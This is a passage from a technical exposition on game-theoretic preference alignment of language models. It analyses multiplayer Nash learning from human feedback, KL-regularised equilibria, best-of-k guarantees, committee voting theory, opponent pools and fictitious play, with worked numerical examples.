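One property that does survive concerns players who coordinate through a common random signal, which tells each player which response to give. The arrangement is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player would gain by ignoring the signal and committing in advance to one fixed response. Cai, Candogan and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum polymatrix game, the players' individual policies under such an arrangement form an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the cycle, for example, three models could use a shared signal to give three different responses every time, rotating who gives which. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The responses are more varied than if the models chose independently, but each model still answers A, B and C a third of the time each.

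None of these results covers the win-against-all game, whose payoff doesn't split into pairs.

### Adding the KL penalty

With the penalty, player $i$'s payoff is its average win rate minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two-player version also adds the opponent's penalty to a player's payoff, but the player can't influence that term, so it doesn't affect the player's choice.

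If all rivals use the same policy $\pi$, the average win rate of a response $y$ is $P(y \succ \pi)$, so the best response is the same as in the two-player game. A symmetric equilibrium therefore satisfies the two-player fixed-point equation, which has one solution and does not depend on $n$.

The penalty also removes the exception for ties. To see why, suppose there were two equilibria, one with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and the other with $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$. In the first, every policy is a best response, so

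$$\tau \log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} P(y \succ \pi_j) + \text{constant}$$

and the same holds for the second with $\rho$ in place of $\pi$. Subtract one equation from the other, so that the anchor cancels. Then write $d_i(y) = \pi_i(y) - \rho_i(y)$, multiply both sides by it, and add up over all responses and players:

$$\tau\sum_i\sum_y d_i(y)\log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\rho_i(y)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}\sum_{y,y'} d_i(y)\,P(y \succ y')\,d_j(y')$$

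The constants have dropped out because each $d_i$ sums to zero. On the right, the term for players $i$ and $j$ and the term for $j$ and $i$ add up to $\sum_y d_i(y) \cdot \sum_{y'} d_j(y')$, because $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$. This product is zero, so the whole right-hand side is zero. On the left, $d_i(y)$ and the logarithm have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the sum is zero only if $\pi_i = \rho_i$ for every player. This last step uses the strict convexity of the penalty, and it fails when $\tau = 0$.

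So there is only one equilibrium, and it must be symmetric. Uniqueness was the missing step in Wu and colleagues' claim that the policies coincide, so the claim is correct for the average rule with a penalty. The argument is a special case of Rosen's 1965 uniqueness condition for games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy.

In the example with the tie, the penalty selects one of the many maximal lotteries. The inequality that bounded the regularised policy's losses in the two-player game also implies that this policy is at least as close to the anchor, in KL divergence, as every maximal lottery. As $\tau$ shrinks, the equilibrium therefore approaches the maximal lottery closest to the anchor. With a uniform anchor, all three players split their answers evenly between A and B in this limit.

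Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, reaches the same conclusions in a more general setting, where each model has its own weights for the models it is compared with. The average-win-rate game is the case in which all the weights are $1/(n-1)$. If the models share a judge, an anchor and a penalty, their only shared equilibrium policy is the regularised NLHF policy (his Corollary 4.3). Neither the weights nor the number of rivals changes this solution.

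Vojnović rules out equilibria in which the models disagree, for any penalty, when the weights are reciprocal, for example when each model gives another the same weight as it receives (Proposition 4.1(d)). The average-win-rate game satisfies this condition. For one-sided weights, he proves that the equilibrium is unique when $\tau > 1/2$. That is a very strong penalty, since it would move the share of A from 50% to less than 55% in the 60/40 example with an even anchor.

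Proposition 4.1(d) also allows each model its own anchor and penalty. The equilibrium is still unique, but the models no longer share the same policy. In the 60/40 example with anchors split evenly between A and B, players with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.02$ choose A 73% and more than 99% of the time, respectively. These are the same shares as in the two-player game, and they don't depend on the opponents.

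The penalty weakens the NLHF guarantee, and adding players doesn't restore it either. Vojnović shows that a rival can beat the shared policy with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \tau\log(1/\mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the anchor's smallest probability for any response. With two responses, an even anchor and $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is 56.9%, while the true maximum is 52.7%. The bound is of little use for real text. If the anchor gives each word of a 100-word response a probability of one half, the bound is below 100% only when $\tau$ is under about 0.007.

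### The dispute over what more players add

Wu and colleagues write that using more than two players reduces the variance of the gradient (the direction in which each training step adjusts the model), stabilises optimisation and captures diverse preferences more precisely. They also expect it to cover those preferences better and to make changes from one version of the model to the next smoother. Cai and Zheng reply that solving the multiplayer game "does not offer a theoretical advantage" over NLHF, because the NLHF policy already solves it.

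The two sides are partly discussing different things. Gradient variance, stability and smoothness describe how training proceeds, while Cai and Zheng's reply concerns the equilibrium. They are right about the equilibrium, and the result is stronger than their remark, because apart from exact ties the game has no other. "Coverage" could refer to either training or the equilibrium. More opponents may well improve coverage in the sense that training tries a wider range of responses. But if coverage means that the final policy serves a wider range of users, adding players with the same judge can't improve it at equilibrium.

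The claims about the path also require more than a larger $n$. Suppose all players start from the same model and follow the update from which Wu and colleagues derive their method. Because the policies are identical, their geometric mean is the policy they share, and the average win rate equals the win rate against any one opponent. Each step is then the same as in two-player self-play with no anchor, and the players stay identical. If two-player training circles the equilibrium, $n$-player training will circle it too.

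In practice, win rates are estimated from samples, and more samples reduce the variance of the estimate. When a response's true win rate is 1/2, a single verdict has a variance of 1/4, and the average of $m$ independent verdicts has a variance of $1/(4m)$. The variance is the same whether the $m$ opposing responses come from $m$ copies of a model or from one model sampled $m$ times, so a two-player method can get the same benefit by drawing more responses. Using different rivals reduces the variance only slightly further. If a response beats one rival 40% of the time and another 60% of the time, averaging one verdict against each gives a variance of 0.120, compared with 0.125 for averaging two verdicts, each against a rival picked at random from the two.

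Any larger advantage must therefore come from differences between the opponents. Wu and colleagues argue that training against a blend of several past versions prevents abrupt shifts and stops the model from overfitting to the quirks of the latest one. This is plausible and consistent with the equilibrium analysis, but their main evidence is the benchmark scores of finished models, which depend on where training leads as well as on how it gets there. Cai and Zheng accept that training with diverse opponents gave better results than NLHF, but they point out that using different opponents breaks the symmetry, so that training "no longer solves the original game". The practical benefit thus seems to require opponents that differ, while the equilibrium guarantee assumes that all players are identical. Both could hold in the same training run only if the opponents start out different and become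 identical by the end, as the recent checkpoints of a converging model would.

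## Equilibria when a policy must beat all its rivals at once

Adding players doesn't change the solution when the score is the average win rate, but it can when a response must beat all its rivals at once. In that case, a response that only some users like becomes more valuable as more rivals choose the popular one. Cai and Zheng build on this effect in a framework they first posted in January 2026 and revised in November.

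### The best of k responses

For each prompt, the *k-sample policy* $\pi^{\otimes k}$ draws $k$ independent responses from a single policy $\pi$, and the user takes the best. It wins against a policy that gives one response if the user prefers at least one of the $k$ responses to the rival's. Cai and Zheng look for $k$-sample policies that win with probability at least $f(k)$ against every such rival, on every prompt. NLHF achieves this for $k=1$ with $f(1) = 1/2$. Their larger aim, *asymptotic universal alignment*, is a family of policies, one for each $k$, for which $f(k)$ tends to 1 as $k$ grows.

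Such a guarantee protects minority preferences. If more than a fraction $1 - f(k)$ of users prefer the same response to all others, the policy must sometimes give it, because otherwise a rival that always gave it would win more often than the guarantee allows.

Even a policy that picks uniformly from all possible responses makes $f(k)$ reach 1, but only once $k$ is about as large as the number of possible responses. The useful question is how fast $f(k)$ can rise.

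### Why more samples may not help NLHF

In the 60/40 example, the NLHF policy always answers A, so $k$ samples from it are $k$ copies of A. A rival that answers B wins with the 40% who prefer B, and the model stays at 60% however many samples it draws. With a 51/49 split, it stays at 51%. Cai and Zheng state the general result in Proposition 4, which says that for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, there is a population for which no number of samples from the NLHF policy guarantees more than $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$.

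The collapse onto A depends on counting a tie between two single responses as half a win, as NLHF does. Cai and Zheng's main rule for users with fixed rankings gives ties to the side that offers $k$ responses. Under that rule with $k=1$, against a policy that answers A with probability $p$, a rival that answers A wins with probability $0.6(1-p)$ and a rival that answers B wins with probability $0.4p$. The safest policy equalizes these probabilities by setting $p = 0.6$, so it doesn't collapse onto A.

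The result also depends on lasting disagreement between users. Suppose instead that all users are alike and choose with fresh noise each time, following the Plackett-Luce model with weights of 3 for A and 2 for B. Then $k$ copies of A beat B with probability $3k/(3k+2)$, which is 75% for two copies and tends to 1 as $k$ grows. More generally, if one set of Plackett-Luce scores describes every user, $k$ copies of the top response beat any single response with probability at least $k/(k+1)$. NLHF therefore achieves the best possible general guarantee in this case, as the next proof shows.

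### A guarantee of k/(k+1)

When users disagree, the remedy is to train for the win-against-all game with $k+1$ players. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that all the players use at a symmetric equilibrium.

Suppose we draw $k+1$ responses independently from $\pi^*$ and show them all to one random user. Because the responses are all drawn in the same way, each has the same chance of coming first. These chances add up to exactly one if ties are split evenly, and to at most one if ties count as losses. So any given response beats the other $k$ with probability at most $1/(k+1)$.

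That probability is also each player's payoff at the equilibrium. By the definition of equilibrium, a player who switched to another policy $\pi$ could not earn more:

$$P\big(\pi \succ (\pi^*)^{\otimes k}\big) \;\le\; P\big(\pi^* \succ (\pi^*)^{\otimes k}\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The $k$ samples win whenever the single response doesn't. They therefore win against every rival policy with probability at least $k/(k+1)$, which is 67% for two samples, 80% for four and 90% for nine. For $k=1$, this is the NLHF guarantee. The proof works for fixed rankings and for mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, even when the population has majority cycles.

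No method can promise more for every population. If all responses have the same Plackett-Luce score, any $k$ of them beat another one exactly $k/(k+1)$ of the time, so the choice of policy makes no difference. For fixed rankings, Cai and Zheng take a population spread equally over all possible rankings of $m$ responses. A set of $k$ responses can't include everything, so some response $y$ appears in it with probability at most $k/m$. Whenever $y$ is missing, it beats the whole set with probability at least $1/(k+1)$. The set's win rate against $y$ is then at most

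$$\frac{k}{k+1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

which approaches $k/(k+1)$ as $m$ grows. With four samples and a thousand possible responses, the limit is 80.08%.

Both limits also apply to a model that chooses its $k$ responses jointly instead of drawing them independently. Earlier work in voting theory implied that some distribution over sets of $k$ responses achieves $k/(k+1)$. But there can be as many as $m^k$ such sets, and self-play would need two separate models because the two sides have different tasks. Cai and Zheng's new result is that independent draws from an ordinary policy do equally well in the worst case, though they can do worse in particular cases. In the 60/40 example, a model that always offered the pair {A, B} would give every user their favourite, while two independent draws are often the same response.

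### The 60/40 example with more players

Take three players, so $k=2$, with ties split evenly. Suppose each rival answers A with probability $p$. A player facing them has three cases to consider:

| Rivals' answers | Probability | Payoff for answering A | Payoff for answering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | $p^2$ | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| One of each | $2p(1-p)$ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B and B | $(1-p)^2$ | 0.60 | 1/3 |

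A's average lead over B, weighted by the probability of each case, is $(0.8 - p)/3$. A is better when the rivals give it less than 80% of the time, and B is better when they give A more often, so the only symmetric equilibrium is $p = 0.8$. Each player then earns 1/3, so two samples from this policy win two thirds of the time against any single response.

For general $k$, the same calculation gives the condition

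$$0.6\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p} \;=\; 0.4\,\frac{1-p^k}{1-p}$$

For $k=1$ the two sides of the equation are 0.6 and 0.4, so A is always better and the players never give B. For $k=3$ the solution is $p \approx 0.68$. As $k$ grows, both powers go to zero and $p$ tends to 0.60, the share of users who prefer A.

If ties count as losses, a player who answers A wins only when the user prefers A and every rival answers B. The probability of this is $0.6(1-p)^k$, compared with $0.4p^k$ for answering B. Setting these equal gives $p/(1-p) = 1.5^{1/k}$, so $p$ is about 0.55 for $k=2$ and tends to 1/2 as $k$ grows. Because a player can win only by giving an answer that no rival gives, having many rivals pushes the players towards an even split whatever the population's shares.

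| $k$ | A's probability, ties split evenly | A's probability, ties count as losses | Guarantee at equilibrium | Guarantee for $k$ copies of A, ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 91% | 60% |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 100% | 60% |

With two possible responses and ties split evenly, a player facing $k$ rivals never chooses the minority response in equilibrium if the share preferring it is $1/(k+1)$ or less. For $k=2$, if the share $a$ preferring the majority response is between 1/2 and 2/3, players choose that response with probability $3a - 1$. Above 2/3, they always choose it.

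These comparisons use NLHF without its KL penalty. With an even anchor and $\tau = 0.1$, the regularised NLHF policy gives A 73% of the time. Two samples from it win at least 66.0% of the time with ties split evenly, close to the best possible 66.7%. At $\tau = 0.02$ this minimum falls to 60.3%. So an ordinary penalty may already prevent much of the collapse, but only if the anchor gives the minority's response, B, a reasonable probability.

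### Different models and other policies

In the asymmetric equilibrium (A, A, B) of the 60/40 example, neither policy is a good choice for repeated sampling, because two copies of A guarantee 60% and two copies of B guarantee only 40%.

As a group, however, the models do have a guarantee. With ties split evenly, the $k+1$ payoffs add up to one, so at least one player earns no more than $1/(k+1)$. At an equilibrium, no other policy in that player's place could earn more than this either. The remaining $k$ models, giving one response each, therefore win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any single response. In the example, removing one of the A players leaves the pair {A, B}, which wins at least 70% of the time, compared with 66.7% from sampling the symmetric policy twice. However, the developer has to train and run two different models.

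A policy can also reach $k/(k+1)$ without being an equilibrium, if ties count as losses for the single response. In Cai and Zheng's example, a share $k/(k+1)$ of users prefer A and the rest prefer B. Always answering A then secures $k/(k+1)$. Yet if every player did so, each would earn 0, and any one of them could earn $1/(k+1)$ by switching to B. For $k=2$, the symmetric equilibrium gives A only about 59% of the time.

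If ties are split evenly, the policies with the guarantee are the same as the symmetric equilibria. When all players use the same policy, each earns exactly $1/(k+1)$. If no rival can earn more than that against $k$ samples of the policy, no player can gain by switching, so the policy is a symmetric equilibrium.

### When the number of responses changes

A developer may train a policy for one number of samples and deploy it with another. Cai and Zheng show in their Theorem 4 that a policy with the $k/(k+1)$ guarantee, sampled $\ell$ times, still wins with probability at least

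$$\frac{\min\{k, \ell\}}{k+1}$$

This holds because each extra sample adds no more, on average, than the one before, so the first $\ell$ of $k$ samples provide at least a fraction $\ell/k$ of the total win rate. The bound is weak for small $\ell$. A policy trained for nine samples is guaranteed to win only 10% of the time when the user sees one, compared with 50% for NLHF. The actual loss can be much smaller. In the 60/40 example, the policy trained for two samples wins at least 48% of the time when the user sees one, counting ties as half.

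Drawing more than $k$ samples doesn't raise the guarantee, because the policy may never give the answer a minority prefers. If a third of users prefer B and ties are split evenly, the policy for $k=2$ always answers A, and ten samples from it still lose to B a third of the time.

The rival may also offer several responses. A set of $\ell$ responses beats the model's $k$ only if one of its members does, and each member does so with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. The model therefore wins with probability at least $(k+1-\ell)/(k+1)$ against any rival that offers $\ell$ responses, even one that coordinates them (Theorem 5). For example, four responses win at least 60% of the time against any pair. For general preferences, the model cannot guarantee a win rate above $k/(k+\ell)$, which is 67% for four responses against two. The best guaranteed win rate against a rival that coordinates its responses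 is still unknown for $\ell > 1$.

If the rival also draws its $\ell$ responses independently from one policy, the model can guarantee a win rate of $k/(k+\ell)$, which is the best possible. This result requires a somewhat narrower class of preferences, in which each type of user assigns every copy of a response its own utility, independently of the others and of what else is available. The class still includes fixed rankings and mixtures of Plackett-Luce models. Within it, the model's win rate is concave in its own policy and convex in the rival's, so a two-player minimax theorem applies, as it does in NLHF.

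A short calculation links this two-player game to the one with many players. Let both sides draw from the same policy, and write $n = k + \ell$ for the total number of responses. Fix one of the model's responses as $y$, and let $u(y)$ be the probability that $y$ comes first among all $n$, with ties split evenly. The other $n-1$ draws are interchangeable, so each comes first with probability $(1-u(y))/(n-1)$. The model's side wins with probability

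$$u(y) + (k-1)\,\frac{1-u(y)}{n-1}$$

This increases with $u(y)$, the payoff for answering $y$ in the $n$-player win-against-all game. So a small change of policy helps the model in one game exactly when it helps a player in the other. Because the win rate is concave, if no small change helps, no large one does either. The best policy for $k$ samples against $\ell$ is therefore the symmetric equilibrium of the $(k+\ell)$-player game. In the 60/40 example, giving A about 68% of the time is best for three samples against one, two against two, and one against three.

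The solution therefore depends on the total number of responses competing for the user's choice, however they are divided among players. Two players with several responses each lead to the same policy as many players with one each.

### Learning the policy by self-play

Because the game is symmetric, a single model can play every part. To estimate a response's payoff, the developer samples $k$ more responses from the current policy and measures how often a user picks the original. Cai and Zheng prove three results about this kind of training.

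Their Proposition 5, the fixed-point result, also shows that a symmetric equilibrium exists. It implies that if training by repeated steps towards higher payoffs settles anywhere, it settles at such an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that training will settle. In the 60/40 example with $k=2$, training does settle if the steps are small, because A's lead of $(0.8-p)/3$ pushes $p$ towards 0.8 from both sides.

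Proposition 6 covers *no-regret* algorithms, which are learning rules whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. After $T$ rounds, the developer picks one of the $T$ checkpoints at random for each prompt and draws all $k$ responses from it. This mixture wins with probability at least $k/(k+1)$ minus the average regret. For standard algorithms the average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. As with the average-iterate results for NLHF, the developer has to keep every checkpoint.

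Corollary 1 applies to the final policy and uses the two-player form of the game. When $k \ne \ell$, the two sides have different tasks, which would normally require two models. But if both sides use the same policy and ties are split evenly, their combined win rate is fixed, so any direction that helps one side hurts the other equally. Both sides then make the same update and stay identical, so one model is enough. Cai and Zheng combine this with COMAL, the two-player method that periodically moves its anchor, and prove that the final policy converges to a solution.

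That result gives no convergence rate. It also assumes that the starting policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as some solution, which is as doubtful for language models as it was for COMAL. Finally, it assumes exact updates, whereas a real training run would estimate them from a limited number of group comparisons.

### Committees in voting theory

Offering a user several responses resembles electing a committee. In some elections, every candidate loses to some other candidate by a majority. *Condorcet Winning Sets*, by Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, proposed choosing a group of candidates in such cases. A group is a *Condorcet winning set* if, for each candidate outside it, at most half the voters prefer that candidate to every member. In the three-way cycle, any two of the three responses form such a set, because only one user in three prefers the remaining response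 to both.

Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that every election has a winning set of at most six candidates, however many people vote or run. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*, lowered the bound to five. Some elections need three, and Charikar and colleagues conjecture that three always suffice. The smallest size that always suffices was still unknown in September 2026, according to Colinot and Newman (2026), in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*.

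The proof for five candidates also relies on repeated sampling from one distribution. In the version by Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, a fixed-point theorem supplies a distribution $D$ for any chosen threshold $t$. Each candidate's rank with a voter is the probability that the voter prefers it to a random draw from $D$. The distribution has the property that no candidate ranks above $t$ with more than a share $1-t$ of voters. Now draw $k$ candidates from $D$. For any one voter, the chance that none of them is good enough to rule out every challenger ranked at or below $t$ is at most $t^k$. Some committee must do at least as well as the average, so it fails at most a share $t^k$ of voters in this way. A challenger can beat the whole committee only with those voters or with the ones who rank it above $t$, a share of at most

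$$1 - t + t^k$$

For $k=5$, the best choice of $t$ makes this about 0.465, just under half. For $k=4$ it is about 0.53, so the argument does not extend below $k=5$.

These theorems concern a fixed committee, while Cai and Zheng's guarantee is an average over random ones. Under the theorem for five candidates, up to 46.5% of voters may prefer a challenger to the committee. Against five random samples at equilibrium, a challenger wins at most 16.7% of the time (1/6). Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a challenger to a fixed committee can exploit whatever that committee lacks, while a challenger to a random one must be chosen before the draw. Charikar and colleagues describe elections in which, for every fixed committee of size $k$, a share of voters close to $2/(k+1)$ prefers some challenger. This is about twice the bound for random committees. The random version seems more relevant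 to a model, because each user's request brings a new draw. A company that wrote five standard answers to a common question would have a fixed committee.

### Can a game reproduce the population's shares?

If 60% of users prefer A, one might want a model to answer A 60% of the time. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this goal, which they call *preference matching*, in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores $r(y)$, the target policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. NLHF misses this target because it gives all the probability to the response with the highest score.

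Shi and colleagues ask whether another payoff would work, keeping the two players but replacing the win rate $P(y \succ y')$ with $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$, where $\Psi$ can be any smooth function. They prove that no such function makes the target the unique equilibrium for every possible set of scores. A unique equilibrium that uses every response must leave the opponent indifferent between all its options. For this to hold for every target, the payoff between two different responses must have the form $a/x + b$, where $x$ is the ratio of their target probabilities. The constants $a$ and $b$ must then depend on the total number of responses, but $\Psi$ depends only on the win rate. A payoff that includes this number works, but the number is enormous for a language model. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous function with kinks could succeed, and whether a regularisation term would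 help.

The win-against-all game lies outside this theorem because its payoff compares whole groups of responses. With ties split evenly, it approaches the population's shares as $k$ grows, and 0.60 in the example is a case of this. Suppose users have fixed rankings over a finite set of responses, and a share $s_y$ have $y$ as their favourite. A player who always answers $y$ wins these users, but has to split them with any rivals who also answer $y$. Averaged over the number of such rivals, this is worth

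$$s_y\,\frac{1-(1-\pi(y))^{k+1}}{(k+1)\,\pi(y)}$$

No answer can earn more than $1/(k+1)$ at equilibrium, so

$$\pi(y) \;\ge\; s_y\left[1-(1-\pi(y))^{k+1}\right]$$

For large $k$ the bracket is close to 1, since otherwise almost no rival would answer $y$, and $y$ would earn far more than $1/(k+1)$. In the limit, the policy gives each response a probability at least equal to the share of users whose favourite it is. The shares and the probabilities each add up to one, so they must be equal. If the users' rankings follow a Plackett-Luce distribution, these shares are Shi and colleagues' target.

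This result is fragile. It holds only in the limit, and a response that 1% of users like best may get no probability until $k$ reaches about 100. If ties count as losses, the limit in the 60/40 example is an even split. If the randomness comes from fresh noise in each comparison rather than from differences between users, the equilibrium policy gives only the top response for every $k$, even with the same pairwise win rates.

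Matching the shares also means giving up *Condorcet consistency*, which Shi and colleagues define as always giving the Condorcet winner when one exists. They show that NLHF and a wide range of other payoffs have this property. In the 60/40 example, a Condorcet consistent method has to answer A every time. That is reasonable when the user sees one response, but when the user sees several, the others just repeat the first.

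### Missing experiments and the choice of response

Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models and leave them to future work. The MNPO experiments can't substitute for them, because MNPO trains on pairwise win rates. The theory assumes a finite list of responses and a way to tell when two are the same, but two sampled texts are almost never identical. If a simulated judge used one set of scores and added fresh noise to each text, training would reward more copies of the top response and the policy would collapse as before. The policy can keep minority responses only if the judge represents different users whose tastes persist across comparisons. That requires data on which comparisons came from the same person, or a good model of how people differ. The self-play methods still look practical for small $k$, as Cai and Zheng argue, because they need only one model and a few extra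 samples per prompt.

The other objection is that somebody has to pick the best response. Users may not want to read several answers, and an automatic selector makes mistakes, as Cai and Zheng acknowledge. The 60/40 example gives an idea of how good a selector must be. Take the equilibrium policy for $k=2$ with ties split evenly, which gives A with probability 0.8. Its two samples differ 32% of the time. If the selector then finds the user's favourite with probability $s$, the share of users who end up with their favourite is

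$$0.64 \times 0.6 + 0.04 \times 0.4 + 0.32\,s \;=\; 0.40 + 0.32\,s$$

With a perfect selector this is 72%, compared with 60% for a model that always answers A. The two are equal when the selector is right 62.5% of the time ($s = 0.625$). A selector that knows only the population's overall preferences would always pick A and be right 60% of the time, which leaves users slightly worse off than if the model had always answered A. Users therefore benefit only if they choose for themselves or the selector knows something about the particular user.

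## What a fixed or varied pool of opponents does to the solution

The equilibria described so far assume that every player can change its policy. In a training run, the developer chooses the opponents, and some of them may never change. That choice decides whether training looks for an equilibrium or only for a best response to the current opponent pool. When the score is the average win rate, there are four cases:

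| Opponents | How they change | Where training can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | In step with the model | A symmetric equilibrium |
| Past checkpoints | New ones join, old ones stay or drop out | A symmetric equilibrium, if the old ones lose all their weight |
| Frozen outside models | Never | A best response to the pool |
| Other models in training | Each pursues its own objective | An equilibrium of their joint game, which is the NLHF solution if they share a judge, an anchor and a KL penalty |

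The same loss function can lead to either kind of solution. Munos and colleagues note that IPO, a common training loss, originally trained the model against a fixed opponent, while a later version that samples from the current model approximates the NLHF equilibrium.

When the pool includes past checkpoints, the solution depends on how much weight the old ones have. In the three-way cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Suppose the initial model always answers A and permanently makes up a fifth of the pool, while copies of the current model make up the rest. Without a penalty, training can settle only when the pool as a whole gives the three answers equally often. The current model then has to answer A 17% of the time and B and C 42% each, to compensate for the initial model's As. A rival that always answers B beats this model 54% of the time.

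When a model's opponents are other models in training, the game is stable only if the judge stays the same. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method, Sparta Alignment, in which two models from a pool answer each instruction and the remaining models score both answers. Judges with a better record get more weight, and all the models then train on the results. Because the judges are learning too, the preferences that define the game change from round to round, so the NLHF guarantee, which assumes a fixed judge, does not apply.

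### The best response to a fixed pool

Now suppose the pool is frozen and answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each answer's average win rate against it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.5\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.3\cdot\tfrac23 + 0.2\cdot\tfrac13 \approx 0.517\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.5\cdot\tfrac13 + 0.3\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.2\cdot\tfrac23 = 0.450\\
\text{C:}\quad & 0.5\cdot\tfrac23 + 0.3\cdot\tfrac13 + 0.2\cdot\tfrac12 \approx 0.533
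\end{aligned}
$$

The best response to the pool is to always answer C, which loses to B two times in three. The pool contains every possible answer, including B, but B is too rare for training to guard against it. A best response is guaranteed only a win rate of at least one half against the pool as a whole, so it can still lose to individual members.

This brings back a problem that NLHF was meant to solve. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on enough comparisons between responses from this pool would also rank C first, and a policy trained on it with RLHF and no penalty would always answer C.

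The best response to a fixed pool can lose to another response even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Against a pool that always answers C, the best response is B, which loses to A. If Bradley-Terry scores describe the preferences exactly, however, the same response is best against any pool, so the choice of opponents can affect how fast a model learns but not the unpenalised solution.

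Trained language models show such reversals. Zhou and colleagues compared models using a fine-tuned preference model as the judge. A model trained with MPO had lower win rates against the reference policy than one trained with Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues. The MPO model consistently beat the Nash-MD model head to head, however, so choosing between them by their scores against the fixed opponent would have favored the model that lost their direct comparison.

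*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a card-game experiment, found a larger reversal. In one training recipe, agents always played at least half their games against fixed opponents rather than snapshots of themselves. This recipe came first on all three measures of play against outside opponents, but its agents ranked 17.7th on average when 20 trained agents played one another. A recipe with the same pool but no such minimum did worst of all against language-model players. Training against fixed opponents may prepare a policy for similar opponents but leave it vulnerable to others.

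A varied pool therefore doesn't protect a model by itself. Protection depends on how close the pool's mixture is to the equilibrium, and even a close match doesn't protect a model that moves straight to the best response. If the pool answers A 34% of the time and B and C 33% each, C's advantage is less than 0.2 percentage points, but the best response is still always to answer C.

### What a KL penalty changes

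With a penalty, the best response spreads its probability over several answers, so a small advantage produces only a small shift. Against the 34/33/33 pool, with an even anchor and $\tau = 0.1$, the model answers C 33.9% of the time. Against the 50/30/20 pool, the results with an even anchor are:

| Penalty | A | B | C | Win rate of the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 66.7% |
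| $\tau = 0.02$ | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 56.5% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 53.0% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 50.7% |

These figures overstate the penalty's benefit, because the even anchor is itself the equilibrium and any pull towards it helps. If the anchor instead has the same 50/30/20 split as the pool, the penalised best response at $\tau = 0.1$ is 56% A, 17% B and 27% C. A rival that always answers C beats this model 56.5% of the time and the anchor 53.3% of the time, so training against the pool has made the model easier to beat. Self-play with the same anchor and penalty settles at about 46% A, 24% B and 30% C, which the same rival beats 53.8% of the time.

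*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of self-play to penalties other than KL. It proves that the policy converges to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game if the penalty curves strongly enough and the steps are small enough. The policy always plays against its current self. With a frozen opponent, the same procedure would converge to a penalised best response to that opponent instead.

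### Fictitious play

A pool of past policies can lead to an equilibrium even if each new policy is an extreme best response. In *fictitious play*, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player best responds to the average of all its opponent's past play. Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach the set of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

The reason is that a response ties with itself. Let $q$ be the average of all play so far and $y$ the best response to it, with a margin of $m = P(y \succ q) - \tfrac12$. Adding $y$ to the average with weight $\eta$ gives a new average $q'$, and $y$'s margin against it is

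$$(1-\eta)\left[P(y \succ q) - \tfrac12\right] + \eta\left[P(y \succ y) - \tfrac12\right] = (1-\eta)\,m$$

The more often the players give $y$, the less there is to gain from it, until another response becomes better. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) proves the same for any two-player zero-sum game. As long as the best responses stay the same, each step multiplies the duality gap by $1-\eta$. If play changed continuously, the gap would shrink in proportion to $1/t$. In separate rounds, the players overshoot a little whenever the best response changes, which slows convergence.

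If the players in the cycle start with A and keep their current answer when there is a tie, they give A once, then C three times, B six times, A nine times, C twelve times and so on. The best rival beats the average policy 51.3% of the time after 100 rounds and 50.4% after 1,000. The latest policy never improves, because it always gives a single answer and some rival beats that answer two times in three.

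The margin in this example shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is always at least this fast. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten options where the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs games with rates of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k \ge 2$. One of them has 76 options and a rate of $t^{-1/8}$, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times in the cycle. These games have the same symmetric form as the NLHF game. They were built to be difficult, and tables of real preferences may well be easier, but there is no useful general limit on the number of rounds.

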